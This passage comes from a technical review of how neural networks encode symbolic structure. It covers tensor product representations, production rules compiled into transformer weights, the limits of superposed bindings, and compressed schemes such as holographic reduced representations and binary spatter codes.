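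The same weights can move a phrase such as "all connectionists" or a single noun, provided the result stays within the depth limit. In a passive sentence, the patient moves from depth 1 to depth 2. If the limit is depth 4, the patient can therefore have at most two levels of its own, and any deeper words will be missing from the output.

Miyata, Smolensky and Legendre (1993), in *Distributed Representation and Parallel Processing of Recursive Structures*, began to develop a programming language for networks of this kind, with car, cdr, cons and if-then-else. A program in this language specifies what a network computes, but the network doesn't go through the program's operations step by step. This agrees with Smolensky's view that pop and cdr are mathematical relations between patterns of activity, and that thinking is only occasionally a series of symbol manipulations.

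### What a single matrix cannot do

Active sentences need a different matrix, W_a, and no single matrix can handle both kinds. Changing the subject of an active sentence from "cats" to "dogs" adds (dogs − cats) ⊗ r_0 to the input and should change the agent in the output. The same change in a passive sentence adds the same vector but should change the patient. Under a linear operation, adding a given vector to the input always changes the output in the same way, whatever else the sentence contains, so a single matrix must get one of the two cases wrong.

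The network therefore had to test whether the sentence was passive and then choose a matrix. In the 1993 version, a unit computes the squared distance between the atom in the auxiliary's place and the vector for Aux. The unit turns on only if the distance is zero, and its activity then multiplies the signals that pass through W_p. Both the threshold and the multiplication are nonlinear. The test as described is also fragile, since the slightest error in the code would keep the unit off, so a noisy network would need some tolerance. (Both papers give the auxiliary's place as caddr, the car of the cdr of the cdr, but in the tree they print, that place holds "by". The auxiliary is at caadr, the car of the car of the cdr.)

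Loops raise a similar difficulty. One matrix can reverse all three-letter strings, but none can reverse strings of both two and three letters, because the first letter must move to the second position in one case and the third in the other. A program can reverse a string of any length by repeatedly popping a letter from it and pushing that letter onto a second string. Each round is linear, but the program has to stop when the first string is empty, because an extra round would put an empty element in front of the result.

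beim Graben and Gerth met both difficulties when they encoded minimalist grammars, a formal theory of syntax. These grammars build sentences by merging two trees or by moving part of a tree to the front. The researchers proved that *piecewise* linear operators can do this, meaning that the operator is linear within each case but the tree determines which case applies. Merge, for instance, labels the new root differently depending on whether the first tree is a single lexical item or a larger tree. Their simple sentence processor also relied on what they call an oracle, which rearranged the waiting trees so that the right ones were next in line.

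Tensor products let a network use a fixed matrix to access any position in a structure and move whatever is there. Choosing the matrix and deciding when to stop require nonlinear machinery. Some later networks keep car, cdr and cons as fixed matrices and learn only when to apply them.

### Rules that match, compete and fill in variables

One way to organize this control is a *production system*, a program made of rules that read and write a shared working memory. Each rule, or *production*, has a condition and an action. When the memory meets the condition, the action can add or delete items. Several leading theories of human thought describe the mind as a production system.

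In 1989, Charles Dolan and Smolensky built the Tensor Product Production System. Its working memory held triples of symbols, with each triple encoded as a tensor product of three vectors. In addition to performing linear operations, the system matched conditions against memory, chose among rules, and carried the value of a variable from a rule's condition to its action.

The made-up rule "if x is in the kitchen and x is hungry, then x cooks" illustrates why these steps need more than linear algebra. Suppose Ann and Bob are in the kitchen, Bob and Carl are hungry, and all the symbols have orthonormal vectors. Unbinding the memory with the vectors for "in" and "kitchen" returns Ann + Bob. Unbinding with "feels" and "hungry" returns Bob + Carl. These results sum to Ann + 2 Bob + Carl.

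Bob is the only value of x that meets both conditions, but the network still has to isolate Bob's vector from the sum. It can do this through a competition in which the most active symbol suppresses the others. The network can then substitute Bob for x in the rule's action by forming the product Bob ⊗ does ⊗ cooking and adding it to memory. It deletes a fact by subtracting that fact's product from memory.

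If several rules match at once, the system must also choose one of them, a step known as *conflict resolution*. It can again use competition, this time among units that stand for rules. If it instead added up the actions of all the matching rules, it could put contradictory facts into memory.

### A production system compiled into a transformer

Current language models are *transformers*, networks that keep one vector for each symbol in a text and update these vectors layer by layer. Each layer uses *attention* to pass information between positions. It computes a query, a key and a value from the vector at each position. To update a position, it takes the inner product of that position's query with every position's key, then adds an average of the values to the position's vector, giving more weight to values whose keys have larger inner products with the query.

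Smolensky and colleagues use this mechanism to run productions. A query and a key test the condition, and the value carries out the action. They designed Production System Language (PSL) and compilers that turn a PSL program into the weights of a modified transformer. Since they chose every weight, they know what each connection does.

The main example is a task in which the network must infer a pattern from a single demonstration. The prompt first shows B C V D E turning into D E V B C. It then gives F G V J K L, and the network should continue with J K L V F G. The pattern swaps whatever comes before V with whatever comes after it. The letters have no meaning, so the network can't rely on associations between words.

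A PSL program stores *state variables* at each position. For the K in the prompt, these include the symbol itself, its *region* (the new question), its *field* (the part after V) and whether it is the first symbol in that field. One group of productions parses the prompt to fill in these variables. For example, a production marks V as a fixed divider because it appears in both questions.

Another group of productions generates the answer. If the network has just written J, a production finds the position in the new question whose preceding symbol is J and copies the symbol there, K. Once the network has written L, the last symbol of the field, different productions apply. They identify the field that came next in the example's answer, V, then find the same field in the new question and copy its first symbol.

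Compilation is straightforward because the conditions only compare variables with one another or with constants, and the actions only copy values. In the copying production, the position being updated has a query containing its own symbol, J. Every other position has a key containing its preceding symbol, along with the region of that symbol. The matching position's value vector carries K to the slot for the current symbol. Most of the weights are small identity matrices that copy one variable's slot into another.

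### Why the variables need orthonormal roles

The vector at each position is a TPR in which the state variables are roles and their current values are fillers. The implementation uses one-hot vectors for both roles and fillers, so each variable has its own register. The simulator has 41 registers of 96 units each, or 3,936 numbers per position.

With such vectors, the inner product of a query q and a key k counts the variables on which they agree. The network divides this count by q · q, the number of variables in the query. If the query specifies symbol J in the new question, a key with both properties scores 2/2 = 1, and a key with J in the wrong region scores ½. The network uses only a position that scores exactly 1, by default the leftmost, whereas ordinary attention averages over positions. If nothing matches, the querying position stays unchanged.

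The count depends on the vectors being orthonormal. Suppose three role vectors of length 1 have a cosine of 0.6 with one another, and the fillers a and b are orthonormal. A query for the values a, a and b then has an inner product of 4.2 with the key that matches it exactly, but 4.4 with a key containing a, a and a, so the wrong key scores higher. This happens because the two a's in the query partly match the third a in the key, although it belongs to a different variable.

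The roles can also be distributed, as long as they are orthonormal. Smolensky and colleagues' analysis covers this case, although their programs don't use it. If the roles were linearly independent but not orthonormal, the weights that produce queries and keys could in principle convert them first, as unbinding vectors do.

Writing a new value also takes a nonlinear step. The network doubles the incoming value and adds it to the old one, so the new value has an activity of 2 in its register and the old one has 1. It then keeps only the most active unit in each register and resets it to 1. This replaces the old value and removes small errors before they build up across layers.

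Productions handle branching by setting flags. The production that continues a field sets a flag that blocks the productions that start a new field. Another flag switches the network from parsing to generating. To loop, a program can mark a group of layers to run repeatedly until nothing changes or another condition holds.

### What the compiler proves

A *Turing machine* is a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. At each step, it uses a table that maps its current state and the symbol under its head to the symbol to write, the next state and the direction to move. Turing machines can compute anything an ordinary program can.

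Smolensky and colleagues prove that their framework can run every Turing machine. Each position in the transformer serves as one square of the tape. Its variables record the symbol there, the machine's state and whether the head is present. Five productions carry out one entry in the table:

1. If the head is here and the state and symbol match the entry, write the new symbol and state, and mark the direction of movement.
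2. If the mark points left, place the head on the square to the left and copy the new state there.
3. If the mark points right, do the same on the right.
4. Erase the mark from the old square.
5. Copy the new state to every square.

Each entry therefore needs five layers, and the whole set of layers repeats until no rule applies. A second theorem shows that a single repeating block of five layers can implement a *universal* machine, which can run any table supplied as data. The prompt begins with the table, one entry per position, and attention finds the entry whose state and symbol match the current ones.

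This result depends on repeated layers and an unlimited tape. A network of fixed size can simulate only computations whose tape fits into its positions, and the one-hot codes for those positions get longer as the tape does. The TPR provides the variables that the rules read and write. The computational power comes from exact matching, overwriting and repetition.

The program for the pattern task is much narrower than the theorems. It doesn't allow a symbol to appear twice within one question or one answer, so a prompt about fractions needed different symbols for each pair of brackets. It also can't handle nested patterns, although Smolensky and colleagues report preliminary work on an extension that would.

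### Built networks and trained ones

The compiled network correctly answered the first 1,000 prompts in each of four test sets. One set resembled the training data prepared for other networks. Another used unfamiliar symbols, a third had seven symbols in each variable field, and the fourth had seven variable fields.

The researchers also trained three small transformers on about 280,000 prompts for the same task. On new prompts of the same kind, these networks were right 86% to almost 100% of the time. They scored 63% to 71% with fields of seven symbols, and 18% to 33% with seven fields. All three scored below 1% when the fields contained symbols that had appeared in training only in simple copying prompts. A rule that copies whatever fills a role would have worked equally well for these symbols, so what the networks learned was probably tied to particular symbols.

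The compiled network's perfect scores confirm that the program and compilers work, but they don't show what training would produce. Smolensky and colleagues stress that they studied what transformers can compute, not what they can learn. Unlike standard transformers, their network repeats layers, attends to one position at a time and passes the entire state of one position to the next when it generates text. One parsing rule also requires looking ahead in the prompt, which standard language models cannot do.

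The design suggests specific hypotheses about trained transformers. For example, an attention head in a trained network might attend to the same positions as one of the productions, or all the symbols in a field might share a component of their vectors. But a trained network is unlikely to copy the design layer for layer, because the compiled network uses 29 layers, one per production, while the transformers trained on the task succeeded on familiar prompts with far fewer.

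## Where reasoning with added-up bindings fails

A sum of bindings doesn't record which bindings belong together. Many conclusions depend on that information, so a network can recover every filler exactly and still draw the wrong conclusion.

### Several structures in one sum

Under positional roles, the codes of ab and cd have the same sum as those of ad and cb. Linearly independent role vectors don't help, because both sums contain the same four bindings. The number of possible readings grows quickly with the number and length of the strings. If k strings of length n have no letters in common, there are (k!)^(n−1) ways to regroup their letters by position. That is 2 for ab and cd, 36 for three strings of three letters, and 3.6 million for ten strings of two letters.

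Using the following letter as the role fixes the problem for pairs but not for longer strings. Together, the strings abd and cbe have the same bindings as abe and cbd, because in both cases a and c come immediately before b, and b comes immediately before d and e.

A more general repair gives each structure an index vector of its own:

TPR(ab) ⊗ s_1 + TPR(cd) ⊗ s_2.

Unbinding s_1 now returns the code for ab alone. Exact recovery requires linearly independent index vectors, so storing K structures takes at least K times as many numbers as storing one. One-hot index vectors give each string a separate grid. Overlapping index vectors take less space, but unbinding one string then also returns some of the others.

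Indexing also makes some questions harder to answer. To find the letter that follows an initial a, a network has to unbind with the first position and a, which returns s_1, and then use s_1 to look up the second letter of that string. The second lookup multiplies the stored code by s_1, which came from the same code, so no fixed matrix can do both steps.

Knowledge of which combinations make sense can sometimes replace the index. Smolensky mentions Michael Mozer's pull-out networks, which take a mixture of several objects and use built-in constraints to settle on one coherent object. Such constraints could separate "cats purr" from "dogs bark", but not "Ann sings" from "Bob dances", because Ann could just as well be the dancer.

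### What a linear readout cannot learn

Similar trouble arises when the network holds only one string at a time. Suppose it should answer 1 for ax and by, and 0 for bx and ay. No weighted sum of the numbers in the code gives these answers, because

TPR(ax) − TPR(bx) − TPR(ay) + TPR(by) = 0.

Each binding occurs once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The answers of a linear readout must satisfy the same equation, but the desired answers give 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2. Adding a constant to the readout doesn't help because the constant cancels too. This is the problem of the two dots on a plane again. As Smolensky points out, it arises however the network represents the bindings, so its source is the addition and not the outer product. (Like the equation for QMZ and VMZ, it can also serve as a test of trained networks.)

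Smolensky calls the numbers +1, −1, −1 and +1 an *annihilator* of the four strings. An annihilator assigns numbers to the structures in a set, not all of them zero, so that for every binding, the numbers of the structures that contain it add up to zero. According to Theorem 3.16 in the 1990 article, a linear network can use the Widrow–Hoff rule to learn any outputs for a set that has no annihilator, if the filler vectors are linearly independent and the role vectors are too.

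The strings ax, bx and ay have no annihilator. Only bx contains b and only ay contains y, so both strings must get the number zero, and then ax must too. A linear network can therefore learn the answers 1, 0 and 0 for these three strings. But its answer for by is then 0 + 0 − 1 = −1, when it should be 1. Hebbian learning has trouble even with the three strings. If the vectors are orthonormal, presenting ax produces the output for ax plus half the output for bx and half the output for ay, because bx and ay each share one of their two bindings with ax.

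Most large sets of strings have annihilators. With 26 letters and n positions, at most 25n + 1 codes can be linearly independent, which is 51 of the 676 codes for two-letter strings and 76 of the 17,576 codes for three-letter strings. A linear readout can still learn tasks such as detecting an initial a or adding two digits, because their answers satisfy the same equations as the codes.

One hidden unit is enough to solve the four-string task. Let A be 1 if the first letter is a, and let X be 1 if the second letter is x; otherwise they are 0. A linear readout can compute both. A hidden unit with the activity

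h = max(0, A + X − 1)

is then active only for ax, and 1 − A − X + 2h gives the right answer for all four strings. Smolensky expected that networks would often need hidden units to detect such combinations.

The other repair is a higher-order product, which multiplies a string's letter vectors together. The products f_a ⊗ f_x, f_b ⊗ f_x, f_a ⊗ f_y and f_b ⊗ f_y are linearly independent if the letter vectors are, so a linear readout can give any combination of answers for the four strings. These products also distinguish ab plus cd from ad plus cb. However, each extra letter multiplies their size by the dimension of a letter vector, just as each extra argument does for relations.

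Hidden units make the training examples learnable, but they don't guarantee the right answer for new combinations. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, analysed very wide networks with fixed random hidden units and a trained readout. Their theorem covers inputs whose similarity depends only on how many components they share. TPRs of equal-length strings meet this condition if the fillers and roles are orthonormal. These networks can learn any answers for the combinations in their training data, but their output for a new combination of two components is just a value for one component plus a value for the other.

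This rules out some simple reasoning about sameness. Suppose A, B and C are equivalent to each other, and so are D, E and F. If the pairs AC, DF, AF and DC are all new, the outputs for AC and DF must add up to the same total as the outputs for AF and DC. The network therefore can't judge the first two pairs "same" and the last two "different". It can still learn to order items, because "A is greater than B" depends on the value of A minus the value of B. The theorem doesn't cover networks that also train their hidden units, but Lippl and Stachenfeld found that the theory predicted the behaviour of several deep image-recognition networks on tasks with an additive solution.

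### Two individuals of the same kind

The linguist Ray Jackendoff used the sentence "The little star's beside a big star" to ask how a network can represent two things of the same kind. Gayler, in *Vector Symbolic Architectures Answer Jackendoff's Challenges for Cognitive Neuroscience*, notes that adding the vector for "star" to itself gives a star vector of twice the length, which doesn't represent two distinct stars. Attaching a property to each star isn't enough either. A little star and a red star have the code

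star ⊗ little + star ⊗ red = star ⊗ (little + red),

which could equally describe one little red star.

Facts about people with the same name get mixed up in the same way. Suppose one John Smith is a baker in Rome and another is a pilot in Paris, and a memory attaches all four facts to the vector for "John Smith". Asking for John Smith's job returns baker + pilot, which is a reasonable answer to an ambiguous question. But the memory also supports the false conclusion that a baker called John Smith lives in Paris.

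Giving each person a separate vector, and treating the name as one more fact about them, fixes this. Looking up "baker" then returns the first man's vector and looking up "Paris" returns the second man's, so the system can detect that no one matches both. As with indexed strings, exact recovery requires one dimension per individual. Some other process must also determine whether a new mention of John Smith refers to one of these two men or to a third.

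Gayler instead computes an identity vector from an individual's properties by shuffling the numbers in their combined code. The network multiplies this vector by the original code, which ties the properties together without needing a supply of unused vectors. Two individuals with identical properties still get identical codes, which Gayler considers reasonable. Adding a new fact about someone is more awkward, because it changes their identity vector, so the system has to update the code for everything already stored about them.

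Rules that find a position by its contents can also fail when a symbol is repeated. In the transformer that Smolensky and colleagues compiled from production rules, a symbol that occurs twice in the question produces two matches, and the network continues from the leftmost even when the other is correct.

### Chains of inference

Reasoning in several steps feeds the result of one lookup into the next. Suppose each lookup returns 90% of the right symbol and 10% of a wrong one, and the next lookup treats both parts the same way. The right symbol's share falls to 55% after ten steps and 50.6% after twenty. Without other noise, clean-up at the end would still pick the right symbol, but only by a tiny margin, whereas clean-up after every step would keep the chain exact.

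Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, give a general bound on how errors build up. If each step adds an error of at most ε and can enlarge earlier errors by a factor of up to L, the total after n steps is at most

ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^(n−1)).

With ε = 0.0001 and L = 1.5, the bound is about 0.66 after twenty steps. If every step is exact, the bound is zero for a chain of any length.

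Shah and Zadrozny (2026), in *Implementing Tensor Logic*, ran a long, exact chain of inferences on 1,972 people from the Bible and 1,727 parent–child links. They stored the links in a table with a 1 for each parent–child pair and 0 elsewhere, which is a TPR with one-hot vectors. Each round multiplied the ancestor table by the parent table and added the result to the ancestor table. A step function then turned every positive number into 1, so several lines of descent between two people still counted as one fact. After 74 rounds, the program had found all 33,945 ancestor relationships.

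They also tested two-step chains on a database of 14,541 entities, using learned 256-dimensional vectors and no thresholding between steps. The score was the average of 1 divided by the rank of the correct answer, so a perfect system would score 1, and theirs scored 0.33. A separate test of one-step predictions scored only 0.31, so the two-step result doesn't show that chaining caused the errors.

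For distributed vectors, *Tensor Logic* (Domingos, 2025) proposes converting the results back into definite facts at regular intervals, or even after every rule. The system scores each possible fact, sets the score to 1 if it passes a threshold and 0 otherwise, and builds a new sum of outer products from the facts that remain. This can preserve several correct answers, whereas choosing the nearest symbol keeps only one. However, it requires checking about 3.9 million pairs for a single relation among 1,972 people. If an error pushes a false fact's score over the threshold, later steps treat that fact as true.

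### Gradient Symbolic Computation

Cleaning up each role separately can also produce an impossible combination, such as a singular subject with a plural verb. *Gradient Symbolic Computation* instead settles all the roles together. Its states can blend symbols during processing, but a force gradually pushes them towards valid structures.

Tupper, Smolensky and Cho (2018), in *Discrete symbolic optimization and Boltzmann sampling by continuous neural dynamics*, describe a state by numbers y, one for the amount of each filler in each role. A function called harmony, which is the negative of energy, measures how well the fillers fit together:

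H = ½ yᵀWy + bᵀy.

The vector b scores individual bindings, and the matrix W scores pairs of them. W can therefore give high scores to a paired with x and b paired with y, which no linear readout can do.

A second function penalizes blends:

Q = −½ Σ_roles { [Σ_fillers y² − 1]² + Σ_fillers y²(1 − y)² }.

Q is zero when every role contains exactly one filler at full strength, and negative otherwise. A role containing half of a and half of b gives −0.19. An empty role gives −0.5, so structures with unused positions need a "null" filler. With no other influences, a role that starts with 60% a and 40% b ends up as pure a.

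The network moves uphill on H + qQ, with random noise added to its movement. The weight q sets the strength of the push towards valid structures. When q is large, every valid structure has a peak near it, so without noise the network would climb the nearest peak and stay there, even if another structure had higher harmony. The amount of noise depends on a temperature T, which the network lowers over time.

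Tupper and colleagues proved three main results, assuming that the filler vectors are linearly independent and so are the role vectors:

- For large q, each valid structure has a peak at a distance of roughly 1/q or less, and the peak's height differs from the structure's harmony by a similarly small amount. If one structure has the highest harmony, the highest peak is therefore close to it.
- At a fixed temperature, as q increases, the network's long-run states concentrate near valid structures, with probabilities proportional to e^(H/T).
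- For a fixed, sufficiently large q, the network converges to the highest peak if T falls slowly enough, in proportion to 1/log(time).

This kind of cooling is extremely slow. The researchers estimate that reaching temperature T takes time of order e^(q/T), so halving the final temperature squares the time, turning a thousand steps into a million. Practical models start with a small q and raise it gradually, which may well work better, but the proofs don't cover these schedules. The proofs also guarantee only that the network will settle on the structure with the highest harmony, even if the weights in W and b give the highest harmony to a false conclusion.

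### New variables and rules about everyone

A role needs a vector before anything can be bound to it, which becomes a problem when a text introduces a new variable, as a proof does with "let n be the smallest such number". A network with a fixed set of registers needs a free one for n. Distributed roles are more flexible. A network with 100 role dimensions and 60 roles can add 40 more roles and still recover every filler exactly. If each new role vector is orthogonal to the existing ones, the old roles can keep their shortest unbinding vectors.

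Smolensky describes a network that extracts the value of one variable and uses it as the role in another binding. The vector for the symbol n could therefore serve as a role too, so the new vector doesn't have to come from a special supply of variables. The network still has to identify n as a variable and store which vector stands for it.

Gayler also discusses variables as targets for substitution. In a TPR, the matrix I + (f_b − f_x) ⊗ v_x replaces every x with b and leaves all other symbols unchanged. Here I is the identity matrix and v_x is the unbinding vector for x. This works well within one rule, but if a second rule in the same structure has its own x, the matrix replaces that one too. Logic programs avoid this by renaming variables each time they use a rule. Using an ancestor rule with three variables 74 times could therefore require 222 names.

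The Bible program needed no variable names, because multiplying two tables applies a rule to everyone in them at once. For example, multiplying the parent table by itself finds all grandparents. Rocha and colleagues point out that this method is exact only for a closed list of individuals. A new person needs a new row and column, which can't be added to a table of fixed size. Distributed vectors relax this limit as long as there are unused dimensions, but the system still has to assign the new person a vector and store their family links. A system that can only use vectors learned in training can't answer questions about that person.

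Some rules also create new individuals with expressions like "the mother of x", which can be applied to their own results without end. Datalog, the logic language behind the Bible program, excludes such rules, while the more powerful Prolog allows them. Domingos acknowledges that handling them with tensors would require an additional procedure for matching expressions with variables.

An external memory is one way to handle new individuals. Rocha and colleagues cite ESBN, a network by Webb and colleagues that stores each item's appearance under an abstract key and passes only the keys to the part that learns rules. ESBN applied learned rules, such as judging whether two items are the same, almost perfectly to items it had never encountered. But all the items in a problem appeared together, so the network never had to find an intermediate individual and use it in the next step, as the grandparent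 rule requires.

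## Compressing bindings into vectors of fixed size

The outer product of two vectors of 1,000 numbers has a million entries, and binding the result to another role vector of that length gives a billion. Short role vectors keep the total down when a structure has only a few possible roles. Otherwise, if the full product is too large, a designer can compress it to the size of its inputs. Words, phrases and sentences then all have vectors of the same length, so any of them can be a filler in a larger structure. *Vector symbolic architectures* are schemes that bind by some kind of multiplication and combine bindings by addition, usually at a fixed vector size.

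### Adding up the diagonals of the outer product

Plate (1995), in *Holographic Reduced Representations*, binds two vectors by *circular convolution*, which adds up the entries of their outer product along its diagonals. If we number rows, columns and positions from 0, the entry in row i and column j goes to position i + j of the new vector. Positions beyond the end wrap round to the start, so

c_k = Σ_i f_i r_(k−i),

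where a negative subscript counts back from the end.

For f = (1, 2, 0) and r = (0, 1, 1), the outer product has rows (0, 1, 1), (0, 2, 2) and (0, 0, 0). The three wrapped diagonals are

- position 0: 0 + 2 + 0 = 2
- position 1: 1 + 0 + 0 = 1
- position 2: 1 + 2 + 0 = 3.

The nine numbers become (2, 1, 3). Binding the filler (2, 1, 3) to the role (1, 0, 0) gives the same code, so the three numbers alone don't determine which pair produced them.

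### Why recovery is approximate

To recover the filler from a holographic reduced representation (HRR), Plate uses *circular correlation*:

y_j = Σ_k r_k c_(k+j).

In the example, this returns (4, 5, 3), which is the correct filler plus 3 in every position. The error is large because r overlaps heavily with shifted copies of itself. Plate therefore draws the entries of each vector at random, with mean 0 and variance 1/n, where n is the vector's dimension. A long vector drawn this way has an inner product of about 1 with itself and close to 0 with any shifted copy.

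However, the small contributions of the n − 1 shifted copies add up. Hiratani and Sompolinsky (2022), in *Optimal quadratic binding for relational reasoning in vector symbolic neural architectures*, calculate that the average squared error for L bindings is (L + 2/n) times the filler's squared length, so even with one binding the error is about as long as the filler.

A single binding often has an exact inverse. The Fourier transform rewrites a vector as the coefficients of waves of different frequencies, and circular convolution multiplies the matching coefficients of its two inputs. Dividing by the role's coefficients undoes the binding if none of them is zero. For r = (0, 1, 1), the coefficients are 2, −1 and −1, and the inverse vector is (−½, ½, ½). Convolving the code (2, 1, 3) with this inverse returns the filler (1, 2, 0). The role (1, −1, 0) has a zero coefficient, and binding it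 to either (1, 2, 0) or (2, 3, 1) produces the same code, (1, 1, −2).

The exact inverse doesn't remove interference between bindings. Suppose the code also contains the filler (1, 0, 0) in the role (0, 0, 1), which makes the sum (2, 1, 4). Convolving with the inverse of r now returns (1.5, 2.5, −0.5). No linear method can always recover both fillers, because together they have six numbers and the code has only three.

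Plate found that, for typical random roles, the exact inverse gives noisier results than correlation once the code contains noise or other bindings, because the inverse divides by some small coefficients. *Learning with Holographic Reduced Representations* (2021) reduces these numerical problems by projecting the vectors before binding them. Plate calls a vector *unitary* if all its coefficients have magnitude 1. For a unitary role, correlation is the exact inverse, so it recovers the filler from a single binding without error, but when several bindings are summed, the others still interfere.

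Clean-up is therefore essential. As with random role vectors in a TPR, it can succeed even when the error is longer than the correct filler. The code only has to contain enough information to recognize the right symbol. Plate calculates that identifying three pairs drawn from 1,024 items takes at most 60 bits, which a vector of 512 numbers can easily hold.

With vectors of that size, Plate encoded "Mark ate the fish" as the sum of a vector for "eat", a binding for the eater and a binding for the food. Unbinding the eater gave a vector whose inner product was 0.62 with Mark and 0.47 with John, the next closest match. The vectors for people share features, which raises the wrong scores. Plate then used the whole sentence as a filler in "Hunger caused Mark to eat the fish". Extracting the eater directly from the vector for this larger sentence gave 0.27 for Mark and 0.23 for Paul. Recovering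 and cleaning up the inner sentence first restores the wider margin, but the clean-up memory must then contain that sentence as well as the individual words.

### Multiplying matching entries

Gayler's *Multiply-Add-Permute* (MAP) binds two vectors by multiplying their matching entries, so it keeps only the main diagonal of the outer product. Its entries are typically +1 and −1. Binding the filler (−1, −1, 1) to the role (1, −1, −1) gives (−1, 1, −1), and multiplying by the role again returns the filler exactly. If the entries are normally distributed instead, recovery is inexact, and by Hiratani and Sompolinsky's formulas its squared error for a single binding is twice that of an HRR.

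*Binary Spatter Codes* apply the same idea to bits. They bind by exclusive or (XOR), which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they agree. If 0 stands for +1 and 1 for −1, XOR is the same operation as multiplication. To combine several bindings, they take the majority bit at each position. The result is again a vector of bits, but it doesn't record the size of each majority.

None of these operations records the order of its inputs. A filler's code is the same whether we bind it to "agent" and then "object", or to "object" and then "agent". In a tree, the positions "left, then right" and "right, then left" have the same code. In MAP and Binary Spatter Codes, two identical steps also cancel, so a leaf two steps to the left has the same code as one at the root.

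The usual remedy is to *permute*, or shuffle, the entries in a fixed way each time a structure moves down a level. For HRRs, Plate suggests shuffling the two inputs differently before convolving them, or giving each verb its own role vectors. Separate role vectors remove most of the ambiguity, but "eater" and "eaten" can still get mixed up when one eating event contains another. *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part I* (2021) lists a scheme that binds square matrices by multiplying them, which depends on order. *Generalized Holographic Reduced Representations* (2024) replaces each number in a Fourier-transformed HRR with a small matrix, and finds no loss of capacity compared with the version that ignores order, provided both use equally many numbers in total.

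### Compressed codes as projections of a TPR

Each entry of a circular convolution is a fixed sum of entries of the outer product. Compressing each binding and then adding therefore gives the same vector as adding the outer products first and compressing the total:

HRR = C × TPR,

where C is a fixed matrix of zeros and ones with n rows and n² columns. Smolensky and Bruce Tesar, in *The Harmonic Mind*, treat HRRs as *contractions* of tensor products for this reason. Hiratani and Sompolinsky write the general form as

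c_k = Σ_i Σ_j P_ijk f_i r_j,

where the numbers P_ijk define the scheme. One choice gives HRRs, another gives MAP's binding, and a third gives the full outer product. The result also covers Binary Spatter Codes in their +1 and −1 form, but only up to the majority vote, which isn't linear.

An HRR keeps the sum of each wrapped diagonal but not the individual entries, so it loses n² − n dimensions. *Geometric Analogue of Holographic Reduced Representation* (2007) adds that what a convolution discards depends on the choice of axes. Rotating the role and filler vectors first changes which information survives the convolution, whereas it changes only the coordinates of a TPR.

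The loss matters less when symbols come from a known list. *Variable Binding for Sparse Distributed Representations* (Frady, Kleyko and Sommer, 2020) proves that binding dense vectors in these schemes is equivalent to tensor product binding of sparse (mostly zero) vectors. For example, with one-hot vectors for 1,000 fillers and 1,000 roles, the TPR of five bindings has a million entries, only five of which are 1. A much shorter vector can be enough to identify those five.

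### Capacity at equal numbers of units

Plate fitted a formula for the dimension an HRR needs to store k pairs of vectors from a list of m:

n = 4.5(k + 0.7) ln(m / 30q⁴),

where q is the probability of making any mistake when checking every possible pair. With 1,000 vectors and q = 0.1%, ten pairs need about 1,500 numbers, and each further pair about 140 more. Plate's proved bound is more cautious and asks for about 4,000 numbers for the same ten pairs.

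Looking up one filler by its role is easier, but short codes still fail. For three pairs and 5,000 candidate fillers, Hiratani and Sompolinsky's formulas imply that an HRR of 96 numbers returns the wrong filler about 17% of the time. Doubling its length cuts this to about 0.5%. They also found a better binding based on octonions, an eight-dimensional number system, which would reduce the error at 96 numbers to about 7%. In their simulations with twenty pairs, however, it no longer had an advantage, and even a scheme with random P_ijk did equally well.

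A TPR can do much better at the same size if the roles are few and fixed. With ten orthonormal role vectors and 150-dimensional fillers, it also has 1,500 numbers, and it recovers any ten fillers exactly without clean-up. A compressed code has particular trouble with fillers that aren't on a known list. Hiratani and Sompolinsky prove, under mild conditions, that with many random bindings its squared error is at least about

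L × N / N_c,

where N is the dimension of the fillers and roles and N_c is the size of the code. For ten fillers of 100 numbers each, an error of 10% would take about 10,000 numbers, the size of the full outer product. The bound assumes one unbinding rule for all random roles, so it doesn't rule out the exact TPR with ten known roles, which needs only 1,000.

The comparison is much closer when there are too many possible roles to give them all linearly independent vectors. A TPR with random R-dimensional roles and d-dimensional fillers contains M = R × d numbers. With L bindings, a typical wrong filler scores about √(L/M) in clean-up, by the same estimate as for random pairs in a grid. An HRR with M numbers has a squared error of about L spread over M dimensions, which also gives √(L/M). At Haley and Smolensky's limit of two bindings per role dimension, a TPR with 50 role dimensions and 100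 filler dimensions holds about 100 bindings, so an HRR of 5,000 numbers should hold about as many. Qiu similarly concludes that the tensor product holds more bindings than elementwise multiplication in proportion to its larger size.

When fillers repeat, the two methods no longer tie, and the HRR does better. In a TPR with overlapping roles, the copies of a filler that occupies k other roles add up along the filler's own direction, so it typically scores about √(k/R). In an HRR, unbinding with the wrong role scrambles the filler, so the typical score is only about √(k/M). With 50 repeats in the codes just described, the repeated filler scores about 1 in the TPR and 0.1 in the HRR. The correct filler also scores about 1, so the TPR often returns the repeated filler by mistake.

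Qiu points out that the tensor product also wastes space when each binding is a product of many vectors but the code contains few bindings, because the tensor is the same size whether it stores one fact or thousands.

### A finite-field scheme that loses the pairing

Chuma and colleagues propose a code that is meant to avoid both the growth Marcus objected to and the noise of HRRs. It uses bits and the arithmetic of GF(2), a number system with only 0 and 1 in which addition is XOR. The binding of role R and filler F is

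R ⊕ shift(F),

where ⊕ is XOR and the shift is a fixed, reversible linear operation on the bits. Applying XOR with R and then reversing the shift returns F exactly, so the scheme works perfectly for one binding.

It fails for two. Combining them by XOR, as the paper does, gives

(R_1 ⊕ shift(F_1)) ⊕ (R_2 ⊕ shift(F_2)) = (R_1 ⊕ R_2) ⊕ shift(F_1 ⊕ F_2).

The right-hand side contains both roles and both fillers but doesn't show which filler goes with which role. "The dog bites the man" and "the man bites the dog" therefore have the same code. Chuma and colleagues argue that the codes differ because the shift treats roles and fillers differently. The shift distinguishes a role from a filler within one binding, but exchanging fillers between bindings still leaves the code unchanged.

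Unbinding R_1 from the sum returns the XOR of F_1, F_2 and a shifted copy of R_2. If the vectors are random, about half the bits of the result differ from F_1, so it is no closer to F_1 than to an unrelated vector, and clean-up cannot identify F_1. The majority vote in Binary Spatter Codes avoids this problem because its result still agrees with each binding on more than half the bits.

One of the paper's examples shows how much information the XOR sum can lose. It encodes eight people in a circle, each of whom loves the next. Every person appears twice and each of the two roles appears eight times, so everything cancels and the code is all zeros. The paper recovers the last fact by removing the other seven from this code. Since the code is zero, the answer comes entirely from those seven facts, which the system must already have.

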